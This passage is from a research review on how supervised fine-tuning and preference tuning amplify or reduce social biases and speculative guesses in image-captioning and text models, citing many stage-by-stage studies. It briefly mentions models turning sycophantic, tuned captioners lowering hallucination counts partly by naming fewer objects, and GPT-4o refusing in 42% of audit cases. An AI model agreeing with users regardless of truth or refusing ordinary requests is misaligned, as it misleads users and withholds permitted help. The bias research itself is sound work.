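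Tuning also made people's gender easier to label. The gender label stayed the same in all 16 frames for 88.5% of the videos before tuning and for 94% to 98% afterwards. This might explain part of the 6-point increase with HPSv2.0, but it can't explain a fall from 90% to 61%, because the label varied in only 11.5% of the videos before tuning.

### Tuning against hallucination

Much of the preference tuning for image descriptions is meant to stop models from describing things that aren't there. Such tuning might also remove unwarranted inferences, such as guesses about people's jobs, family ties and motives.

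Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used human corrections as preference data. They took about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model, and had annotators rewrite the hallucinated parts. The corrected answer became the chosen output and the original became the rejected one. A variant of DPO gave the corrected words five times the weight of the rest. Such pairs are well suited to removing a habit because the two versions differ only in what the annotator changed.

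Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers, 10% attributes and 5% actions, and the other 7% were miscellaneous. Jobs, relations and motives have no category. Annotators may have corrected some guesses about these under another category, but they could easily have left a plausible guess alone. If a guess such as "boss" stays in both versions, the pair isn't mixed.

The evaluation has a similar gap because its main automated test checks only objects. ChatGPT lists the objects mentioned in an answer, leaving out their attributes, and a program compares the list with COCO's object labels. Like CHAIR, the test does not penalize guesses about who employs whom. The share of answers that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for the tuned model, also called RLHF-V.

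People also checked 146 answers for hallucinations of every kind:

| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| After extra supervised training only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The middle row matters because Yu and colleagues also trained the model on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers. This supervised training accounts for half of the overall 19-point improvement. Preference tuning accounts for all of the improvement on objects and positions, but only a small part of the improvement on numbers.

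The human check had a category for other kinds of error, but the paper doesn't report it separately. The three reported categories add up to 43.8% for RLHF-V, while 55.5% of its answers contained a hallucination, so at least 11.7% of its answers must have contained some other kind of error. The same calculation gives no minimum for Muffin, so these figures don't show whether the other errors became rarer.

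In one of the paper's examples, a guess survives preference tuning. Asked what a man in a photograph is doing, RLHF-V answers that he is giving a thumbs-up and adds that he may be "reacting positively to something that is happening around him". The photograph shows the gesture but not the reason for it. *VIBE* (2025), which tests how models interpret social situations on video, draws this distinction in its definitions, treating a smile as a visual cue and joy as an inference from it.

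#### Fewer objects

More recent work raises doubts about how much these methods improve even the descriptions of objects. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other researchers had tuned against hallucination. The preference data for these versions came from AI feedback, a reward based on CHAIR, the model's own judgements, and answers with deliberately inserted errors.

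| Model | Hallucinated share of object mentions | Real objects mentioned | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four tuned models hallucinate less, but they also mention fewer of the objects in the picture. To find out how much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model end its captions earlier, until it mentioned the same share of real objects as each tuned model. On two sets of 500 COCO images, shortening the captions reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. For HA-DPO, no measurable gain remained after this adjustment. Making the other three write longer captions restored only 2% to 9% of the real objects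 they had lost, because nearly all the extra mentions repeated objects already named.

Captions that mention fewer objects don't necessarily contain less guessing. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but name a third fewer kinds of object. The remaining words might describe colours and positions or speculate about moods and relationships, and an object count would be the same either way. Where tuning makes captions shorter, that alone could reduce guessing, just as it accounts for much of the reduction in hallucination, because remarks about what people may be doing and why would naturally come late in a long caption.

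Other methods target what may be more direct causes of guessing. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions with the image hidden, and used those answers as rejected outputs. Without the image, the model has to guess what is usual, such as a brown bear when the picture shows a polar bear. The same training could plausibly discourage a model from calling a man in a suit a "boss". But "bias" in this study means relying too heavily on the text or the image alone, and its tests cover hallucination and common-sense assumptions, not social groups.

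Rewarding detail could instead make a captioning model guess at people's motives more often. *Painting with Words* (2025) tuned a captioning model using PPO, with separate rewards for avoiding hallucinations and for richness. Guesses about motives will become more common if the first reward fails to penalize them and the second counts them as useful detail.

### The missing experiment

No study found so far compares a model's captions of the same images before and after tuning on human preferences to measure how much they repeat caption writers' habits. Qiu and colleagues measured gender errors before and after tuning, but the tuning didn't use human preferences. Cai and colleagues used reward models built on human preferences, but for videos. Yu and colleagues had image descriptions and human corrections, but didn't count how often the model guessed people's jobs or check whether it labels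 some groups more often than others. The closest match is *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied disability by applying DPO to captions of COCO images, with a language model as the judge.

Comparing finished models can't replace this experiment. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 20 models by attaching a photograph of a supposed user to requests unrelated to the person's appearance. In stories, the user's gender and race influenced the characters less with commercial models such as GPT-5 than with open models. The researchers note that they can't separate the effects of training data and later tuning, because most developers don't disclose enough about either.

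Much of the material for a direct test is already public. Yu and colleagues released their model and their corrections, and COCO supplies the human captions. A researcher could run the blind comparison described earlier on Muffin and RLHF-V. They would also need a version with only the extra supervised training, to separate the effect of that training from the effect of preference tuning. For gender, they could use a measure from *BioPro* (2025), which scores how often a model uses gendered words for people whose gender the image doesn't reveal.

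An even easier first step would be to read the 1,400 pairs of original and corrected answers and count the guessed jobs, relations and motives in each version. If annotators removed most of these guesses, the pairs contain direct evidence against guessing, and tuning should reduce it. If most guesses appear in both versions, any change in how often the tuned model guesses would have to be a side effect of other corrections.

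## Experiments on text assistants, stage by stage

Researchers have tested the same text model before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning, which nobody seems to have done for captioning models. Most of these tests begin with the base model, which has only learned to continue text. The results conflict. Some biases grew, mostly during SFT, and others hardly changed. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, gender stereotypes became several times rarer.

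### Agreeing with stereotypes

Li and colleagues asked four small language models (three Pythia models and Llama-7B) whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, such as "Black people are drug addicts". The statements paired each of 24 groups with each of 16 stereotypes, in three wordings. Every prompt ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose", and the bias score is the share of answers that meant yes.

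The score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 by the end of training, mostly during SFT, whether the second stage was PPO or DPO. Raters' preferences may be partly responsible for the rise during SFT, because they shaped both stages: the SFT examples were the chosen answers from about 100,000 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Their toxicity results show how the two stages can use the same data differently. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the rejected ones. Toxicity did rise slightly after SFT and then fall, though the changes were small enough to be noise.

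Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whatever the user says. Another of their tests fits this explanation. They described 983 immoral actions to the models and asked whether each was against human morality, so the correct answer was always yes. The share of wrong answers fell from 56.8% before training to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. A model that had simply become more inclined to say yes would look more ethical on this test and more prejudiced on the other.

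The bias score also counts neutral and unclear answers as unbiased, so a base model that rambles instead of answering gets a good score. Part of the rise in measured bias may come from SFT teaching the models to answer the question. Asking about the opposite statements as well would help, because a model that agrees both that a group is lazy and that it is hard-working is showing a tendency to agree more than a stereotype.

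### Negative stories about transgender and nonbinary people

Ovalle and colleagues had models continue a text instead of answering yes or no. Each prompt gave a name and a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then labelled each continuation's regard, meaning whether it portrayed the person positively, neutrally or negatively. The bias measure is the percentage of negative portrayals for transgender and nonbinary identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

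The experiments tested four versions of each model: the base model, the base model after SFT, after DPO alone, and after SFT followed by DPO. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 (13.36–15.86) | 14.58 (13.53–15.65) | 10.90 (9.82–11.96) | 14.73 (13.65–15.87) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 (10.25–12.62) | 12.53 (11.44–13.59) | 7.98 (6.88–8.93) | 15.51 (14.54–16.37) |
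| Llama 7B | 7.02 (5.86–8.29) | 10.16 (9.01–11.24) | 6.84 (5.95–7.88) | 13.59 (12.46–14.77) |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 (2.67–5.16) | 12.28 (11.34–13.28) | 9.48 (8.47–10.46) | 13.06 (12.05–14.01) |

Subtracting one version from another gives each stage's share. The margins below are approximate, because they treat the four versions' results as independent.

| Model | SFT | DPO after SFT | DPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
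| Pythia 2.8B | −0.2 ± 1.6 | +0.2 ± 1.5 | −3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +1.2 ± 1.6 | +3.0 ± 1.4 | −3.4 ± 1.6 |
| Llama 7B | +3.1 ± 1.6 | +3.4 ± 1.6 | −0.2 ± 1.6 |
| Llama 13B | +8.4 ± 1.6 | +0.8 ± 1.4 | +5.6 ± 1.6 |

SFT clearly amplified the bias in both Llama models but not in either Pythia model. DPO then amplified it in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. In Llama 13B, SFT accounts for 8.4 points of the 9.2-point increase, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance, so DPO mostly preserved what SFT had added. Pythia 2.8B started with a large gap, which remained after both stages.

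DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models and increased it in Llama 13B. (The paper counts Llama 7B as a third significant reduction, but a change of 0.2 points is well within the margin.)

The most surprising results are for Pythia 6.9B. DPO with the same preference data and penalty reduced the gap when it started from the base model but increased it when it started from the SFT model. The simplest form of the odds rule can't explain this, because it makes the direction depend only on the reward. A likely reason is that the comparisons contained little evidence about the subject. A search of the three preference datasets for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found about 1,300 examples, many of them from Reddit debates. Most of the change may therefore be a side effect of comparisons about other things, and such side effects can differ between starting models. The gap can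 also shrink just because negative portrayals become rarer for everyone.

Ovalle and colleagues also examined the implicit reward, which is how much more likely a text is after DPO than under the reference model. They compared stigmatising sentences about a transgender or nonbinary group with the same sentences about a binary group. In Pythia 6.9B with DPO alone, the implicit reward was higher for the transgender or nonbinary version in 72% of pairs, even though the gap in the model's own stories had shrunk. Rewards for prewritten sentences can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will write.

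The regard classifier also has a weakness, because it may mark a sympathetic account of discrimination as negative. In one example, the Llama 13B base model continued a prompt about a bigender person with a remark about a slow but important transition. After DPO, the model described the person as "living a lie" and afraid of being fired, though the prompt didn't mention a job. Whether or not this story is sympathetic, it resembles an unwarranted inference in a caption, except that the model starts from a group label instead of a picture.

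### Overt and covert bias

A model can describe a group favourably when the prompt names the group and still make unfavourable guesses about people who talk like its members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, call the first kind of association overt and the second covert. To measure covert associations, they adapted a linguistics experiment in which people hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers.

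Their version, matched-guise probing, gives a language model a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a text with the same meaning in Standard American English. The prompt asks what the speaker is like without mentioning race. For each adjective $t$, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", one can then compute an association score. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, write it as

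$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the African American English version of text $i$, $y_i$ is the Standard American English version, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the adjective. If "lazy" is on average twice as likely after the first version, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference.

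Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. They took the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and averaged their ratings on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt indicated the group only through dialect, the averages were −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

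The strength of the covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, also within chance variation. Given the published spread across nine prompts, a reduction of more than about a sixth looks unlikely, so the result is decent evidence that training did not remove much of the covert bias, but weak evidence that it made the bias worse. The discrepancy between the two kinds of bias, which the paper says human feedback "exacerbates", grew mostly because the overt stereotypes improved.

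GPT-3.5 had also gone through SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning. To come closer to isolating it, Barnhart and colleagues trained their own models. They started from Llama 3 8B and separately applied DPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), all with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. ORPO trains on comparisons without a reference model, and RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

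None of the three methods changed the covert pattern much. Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English, and it still did so after each method, though ORPO changed the pattern most. Mistral 7B, another base model, started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely in place.

Barnhart and colleagues also ran SFT on 100,000 instruction examples before applying DPO, and concluded that SFT "calcifies" biases, or makes them rigid. For adjectives in texts with matched meaning, DPO raised the scores by an average of 0.175 without prior SFT and 0.053 with it. The spread of the changes was 0.031 without prior SFT and 0.005 with it.

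The spread of the scores is more informative than their average. Adding 0.175 to every score would make all the adjectives, good and bad, about 19% more likely after African American English relative to Standard American English, without favouring one adjective over another. The fall in the spread supports the claim of rigidity, but the size of the fall is unclear because the paper calls these figures standard deviations in one place and variances in another.

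However, DPO may change biases less after SFT because the model has less left to learn, rather than because SFT protects biases specifically. A base model has to learn how to behave in a chat during DPO, which can shift many of its probabilities at once. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), so full training might change the associations more. And DPO after SFT clearly increased the gap in negative portrayals in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, so prior SFT doesn't make every bias hard to change.

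### OpenAI's test with users' names

The best evidence that later training can reduce a bias comes from Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They gave OpenAI's models the same request from users with different names and checked whether the answers followed gender stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

Such a pair can also arise by chance, because a chatbot's answers vary. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reverse pairs, in which John gets the advice about nursing:

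$$h=\Pr(\text{stereotyped pair})-\Pr(\text{reverse pair})$$

Suppose a request for project ideas produces an education project for 60% of women and 40% of men, and an engineering project otherwise. A stereotyped pair (education for the woman, engineering for the man) then occurs 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and the reverse pair 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so $h$ is 0.20. If both genders got each kind of project half the time, $h$ would be zero.

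GPT-4o judged the pairs without being told which answer went to whom. Its gender ratings correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings. Correlations for race were lower, falling to 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, but the comparison of training stages used only gender.

That comparison covered four models on 18 kinds of task and a random sample of chats. Each model was tested after SFT but before reinforcement learning, and again in its final form. Stereotypes became rarer in every case. The slope of the best-fit line was 0.21 (0.17 to 0.24), meaning that the final models had about a fifth as much bias as the SFT versions. Elsewhere the paper reports that bias fell by a factor of 3 to 12.

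This improvement is large and consistent, and it's hard to dismiss as a product of the measure. The tuned models' answers vary less, which can lower $h$ without removing the stereotype. If everyone gets an engineering project, $h$ is zero, even though the model has settled on the stereotypically male answer. But less variation can also raise $h$. If the 60% and 40% in the example became 69% and 31%, $h$ would nearly double to 0.38. Less variation alone wouldn't be expected to lower $h$ across all the tasks.

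A better alternative explanation is that the final models were better at ignoring irrelevant information. In the test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system message said that the user's profile, which contained only the name, was irrelevant to 99% of requests. A model that follows instructions better will use the name less, whatever associations it has with that name. This would benefit users, but the associations could remain and show up in other situations.

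The study also started from the SFT model, so it can't show whether SFT had made the bias worse than it was in the base model. Eloundou and colleagues add that other measures taken after SFT may have contributed to the improvement. OpenAI hasn't released the training data or the models from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

### Audits of openly released checkpoints

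Outsiders can study the OLMo family of models more closely because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training data and a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to write short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender in the prompts. They then used another model to label the gender of each main character.

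| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

If half of the base model's characters in some occupation were women, these odds would raise the share to about 70%, 73% and 76%. Most of the change comes with SFT, and the intervals are too wide to be sure that the later stages added anything. But the base model was given a first-person description to continue instead of an instruction, so the prompt may explain part of the difference between the base and SFT models.

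Whether more women means less bias depends on the occupation. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of female characters from 5% to 14% in a male-dominated occupation, which goes against a stereotype, but from 90% to 97% in a female-dominated one, which strengthens a stereotype. At the end, most carpenters in the stories were still men and most secretaries were still women. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the share of women was above their share of the American workforce.

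Imitation of the SFT data doesn't obviously explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that data, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men. Some habits that appear during SFT may therefore be impossible to predict by counting words in the examples.

When the prompt did specify the character's gender, the same checkpoints showed another bias, in how varied the stories were. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Every later stage made stories about men much more varied, while those about women gained little or nothing, so the difference reversed. Counting only how many characters were women would not have revealed this.

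*Monocultural Biases* (2026) ran a hiring test on OLMo checkpoints and also found that most of the change happened at SFT. Age bias became significantly worse at that stage and hardly changed afterwards. The base model's small advantage for Black applicants disappeared at the same stage.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They showed OLMo-2 32B the same claim from the same person and changed only the job, for example from line cook to accountant. The base model was about 0.4 percentage points less likely to call the claim false when the person had the lower-status job. After SFT, it was about 0.4 points more likely to call it false, and later training left the gap at roughly that size.

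These effects are tiny, but they differed between two assistants trained from the same Llama 3.1 70B base model. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 developed the extra doubt about people with lower-status jobs, and Meta's assistant didn't. More than half of Tülu 3's change came at SFT. So whether a base model gains a bias can depend on the examples and comparisons used in later training.

In its final true-or-false verdicts, the base OLMo-2 model favoured people with lower-status jobs by 0.9 percentage points, and after training the two groups were about even. The training therefore appears to correct a bias when only verdicts are counted, but it appears to introduce a new one when probabilities are measured.

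### Why the results disagree

The choice of measure explains much of the difference between these results. Li and colleagues, Barnhart and colleagues, and Ovalle and colleagues all used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Ovalle and colleagues combined with two other datasets. Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and found that agreement with stereotypes more than doubled. Barnhart and colleagues measured the probability of adjectives and found that covert associations hardly changed. Ovalle and colleagues looked at freely written stories and found that the gap in negative portrayals grew or shrank depending on the model. The studies also used different models, but it would be odd to expect such different measures to give the same result.

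Whether later training reduces a bias seems to depend more on whether the comparisons contained evidence about it than on whether the bias was explicit. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews several studies that fit a common summary, that later training reduces explicit bias and leaves implicit bias alone. This pattern makes sense if raters reject an openly racist answer but never see how the model would have answered the same question in another dialect. However, Li and colleagues found more bias with explicit statements, and Eloundou and colleagues found less bias with names, an indirect clue.

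An example from outside social bias supports this. OLMo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on comparisons between chat responses, while OLMo 3 Think was trained with DPO on comparisons between a strong model's reasoning and a weaker one's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage in Instruct but never in Think. The two versions differ in other ways, but DPO itself evidently doesn't produce the preference. By the same reasoning, comparisons about general helpfulness may leave a stereotype unchanged or change it only by accident.

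The studies also have different starting points. Eloundou and colleagues began with the SFT model, while most of the others began with the base model and found the largest changes during SFT. The baseline matters here, as it does for captions, because a bias can fall relative to the SFT model and still be stronger than it was in the base model. There is no evidence that this happened in OpenAI's models, but the company's published comparison can't rule it out.

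Some of the disagreement may come from how prompts are worded. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 7B for thousands of arbitrary choices, such as a random number or a popular butterfly. The share of questions to which it gave mostly the same answer rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% at the end of training. But the share for which it also kept that answer when the question was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. These preferences are harmless, but if stereotypes behave similarly, a test with a single prompt could show strong amplification that mostly disappears when the prompt is reworded.

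### What carries over to image descriptions

In the text experiments, SFT often changed a bias more than preference tuning did, sometimes in ways that its training examples didn't suggest, so it is worth testing a captioning model after each stage. The tests should use several prompts, such as "describe this image" and "what is happening here?", because a bias may depend on the wording.

The difference between overt and covert bias probably carries over to image captions too. The COCO captions of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people differed somewhat even after researchers removed all the racial terms. If raters dislike such terms, preference tuning could remove them and leave the other differences in place. Matched-guise probing could be adapted to test this by changing a person's apparent skin tone in a photograph, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how likely the model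 is to write "boss", "worker" or "suspicious". Running the test before and after tuning would show whether tuning had removed the model's racial associations or only the racial terms.

Results from text can't simply replace such a test. Barnhart and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which accepts images, but they didn't tune it. When dialect was the only clue to race, the model associated very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with African American English. When they added photographs of Black and white people to text in Standard American English, the pattern nearly reversed, and the model associated the same kinds of adjectives with white people.

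Agreement with stereotypes is the finding least likely to carry over to captions, because someone who asks for a caption usually hasn't made a claim the model could agree with. The shift towards female characters may also have little effect. A story about an engineer usually needs a "he" or a "she", while a captioning model can go by the image, or write "person" if the gender isn't clear. The invented hardships are more relevant, because a model that has learned to add trouble at work when a prompt includes "bigender" could do much the same when an image shows a sign of someone's identity.

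## Preference tuning aimed at removing a bias

Most of the text experiments used comparisons about general helpfulness and harmlessness, which contained little evidence about any one bias. A developer can instead build pairs that expose a bias and always choose the output without it. By the odds rule, a habit rejected in nearly every mixed pair should almost disappear, but the measured reductions are often much smaller. Such pairs can also teach a model to leave out true information.

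### Captions and disability

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* began by testing 15 models on 200 synthetic pictures of people. Each model described each picture once with a plain prompt, "Describe the person in the image", and nine more times with prompts suggesting that the person might have a particular kind of disability. These suggestions led many models to speculate. When the prompt suggested that a man in a suit might have a vision impairment, Gemma-3-4B described his steady stance as a sign of heightened spatial awareness.

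A language model judge compared each of these descriptions with the plain one and checked for speculation, pity, and stereotypes such as calling the person inspiring. It found speculation in 25% of the descriptions by InternVL3-2B and 31% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Stereotypes and pity appeared in about 2% or less of the descriptions by both models.

The researchers then tried to remove the problem from these two models with DPO. They took 1,045 COCO images of one person each and generated two captions per image, one neutral and one disability-aware. If the judge flagged the disability-aware caption for any of the three faults, it became the rejected output and the neutral caption became the chosen one. At the rates just given, this would produce only about 260 to 320 pairs.

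The audit reports that DPO reduced speculation more than prompting did in both models, and that it eliminated stereotypes and pity. It gives no figures for this comparison. On the synthetic pictures, asking for a factual, neutral description without assumptions had already cut speculation to 1.9% for InternVL3-2B and 4.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and had reduced stereotypes and pity to zero. If the test images for DPO were about as difficult, DPO reduced speculation by at most 2 percentage points more than prompting did for InternVL3-2B and 5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

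The judge never saw the images and had to treat the neutral caption as its only source of facts, so a guess in that caption counted as correct. For example, Pixtral-12B's neutral description of a man in an apron says that he "might be involved in some sort of manual or culinary work". In a training pair, this guess about his job would be part of the chosen caption. Tuning on such pairs could reduce speculation about disability without reducing guesses about jobs, or could even make those guesses more common.

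The speculation also came from a prompt that practically asked for it. The experiment is decent evidence that DPO can teach a model not to speculate when prompted to, but caption writers guess at jobs and family ties without being asked.

### What a preference for neutral captions can delete

In every training pair, the rejected caption came from a prompt about disability and the chosen one did not. A model could fit these pairs by learning never to mention disability. It could also learn to write less, because the disability prompts had made at least three quarters of these two models' descriptions longer. Either lesson would reduce speculation without teaching the model to tell true statements from false ones.

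If a photograph shows a man in a wheelchair at a desk, the audit's principles allow a caption to mention his disability factually, since it is visible, as long as it is also relevant. But the researchers selected images by the number of people in them, not by whether they showed a disability, and their procedure creates no preference pair in which the preferred caption accurately mentions one. A caption that left out the wheelchair would also get a perfect score for avoiding speculation, stereotypes and pity.

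The experiment can't show whether DPO deleted true information, though the preference pairs give some reason to expect that it did. Such a loss would matter to blind readers, many of whom want accurate information about identity. A low error count can also be misleading. GPT-4o speculated in only 2.7% of descriptions, the lowest rate of any model in the audit, but it refused wholly or partly in 42% of cases.

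A developer could reduce this risk by adding photographs with visible wheelchairs, white canes or hearing aids. For each photograph, a caption that mentions the disability accurately should rank above both one that omits it and one that speculates about it. The captions should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the model can't fit the pairs just by writing less.

### GenderAlign

*GenderAlign* (2024) is an automatically generated dataset of 8,000 short dialogues, each with a less biased answer to choose and a more biased one to reject. It covers stereotypes, discriminatory language, sexism at work and in education, and bias against marginalised genders.

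Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used the dataset to tune three models with DPO. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about short texts. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that go against the stereotype. The researchers then repeated the test, adding to the prompt ten sentences retrieved from a collection of stereotypes.

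| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, with stereotypes in the prompt | After DPO, with stereotypes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.3 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.4 | −1.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

All six scores moved towards zero, but only by 0.6 to 4.6 points. Elsewhere in the study, the 95% intervals overlapped even for a 5.4-point change in Qwen2.5-7B's score, so any one of these drops could be chance. Even if they are all real, most of the bias remained. After DPO, ten stereotyped sentences still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15 points.

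Other BBQ questions contain the answer. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-14B was 2.4 points less accurate on these questions when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. After DPO, the difference was 5.1 points. This change is also small, but it is what one would expect if the model had started to avoid stereotyped answers even when the text supports them.

### DPO and balanced wording

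*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) reports a much clearer failure. The goal was to balance how a model describes people in different jobs, so that nurses aren't described only as caring and engineers only as assertive. The model had to complete phrases such as "The engineer was" with at least one of ten agency words ("confident", "decisive") and one of ten warmth words ("caring", "loyal"). The prompt didn't mention this rule, so the model had to learn it from training.

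Mahesh trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data for 15 occupations, aiming to make them pair words like "ambitious" with words like "caring". Some copies went through SFT on 750 sentences built from 18 templates. Others went through DPO on 750 pairs, which ranked a continuation such as "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs" above "ambitious and driven to create bold structures". After SFT, 99.87% of sentences paired the two kinds of word. After DPO, only about 4.5% did, and 66% contained neither kind. Mahesh concludes that preference learning can rank outputs but can't teach a model that two things must appear together.

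In theory, preference tuning can teach a model to use both kinds of word in a sentence. A reward model can give a high score to sentences with both kinds and a low score to all others, so that tuning favours the former. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 has both kinds at the start, and raters choose such sentences in 75% of pairs where only one sentence has both. At λ = 10, the setting Mahesh used, the odds rule raises their share to 98%.

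The pairs are a more likely cause. The rejected sentence in the example has words about agency but none about warmth. If the other rejected sentences were similar, no pair trained the model to avoid sentences with neither kind of word. Yet three untuned models wrote such sentences 80% to 87% of the time and never combined both kinds, so the DPO model's 4.5% may have been an improvement. DPO can also fit the pairs by making the rejected sentences less likely without making the chosen ones common.

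SFT was the easier task because it only required copying templates filled with words from the scoring list. It also used a learning rate four times as high. Mahesh didn't try DPO after SFT, or preference pairs in which the rejected sentence contains neither kind of word, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered most.

Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) applied DPO after SFT in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, and it helped. They trained a model to rewrite Chinese sentences to remove gender bias while keeping the meaning. Human rewrites were the chosen outputs, and GPT-4 wrote rejected versions that kept the bias, distorted the meaning, or did both. The model's score for overlap with human rewrites rose from 0.218 before training to 0.248 after SFT and then to 0.286 after DPO. With pairs from another debiasing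 project, DPO reached only 0.223.

Overlap with human rewrites doesn't measure bias, so this is only modest evidence that DPO removed more of it. But it suggests that Mahesh's failure came more from the setup than from DPO. Rejecting rewrites that distort the meaning would also help with captions, since it would protect an accurate mention of a wheelchair. Training a model to stop guessing people's jobs should be easier than teaching it balanced wording, as long as it already writes some plain captions.

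### A penalty that stops a habit from growing

A developer who can't fix the comparisons can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops tuning from making a behaviour more common. With $g$ equal to 1 for captions that show the habit and 0 for others, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-c\,g(x,y),\qquad c=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

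As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\lambda r}$ of captions with and without the habit. Subtracting $c$ from the reward of every caption with the habit multiplies its weight by $m_0/m_1$. The two averages are then equal, so the habit stays at its starting rate. If tuning would make the habit rarer without this change, $c$ is zero and the reward stays the same.

In the earlier example, ordinary tuning at λ = 5 raises guessing from 30% to 76%, while a $c$ of about 0.41 keeps it at 30%. Theorem 6 in the paper proves that, of all models that don't exceed the starting rate, the resulting model is closest to the ordinary tuned one. Captions that guess keep the same probabilities relative to one another, as do captions that don't, so raters' other preferences still affect the model.

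The starting rate is the reference model's rate, so if SFT has already doubled a habit, the penalty allows it to stay doubled. A developer who wants less guessing has to set $c$ higher than the theorem requires.

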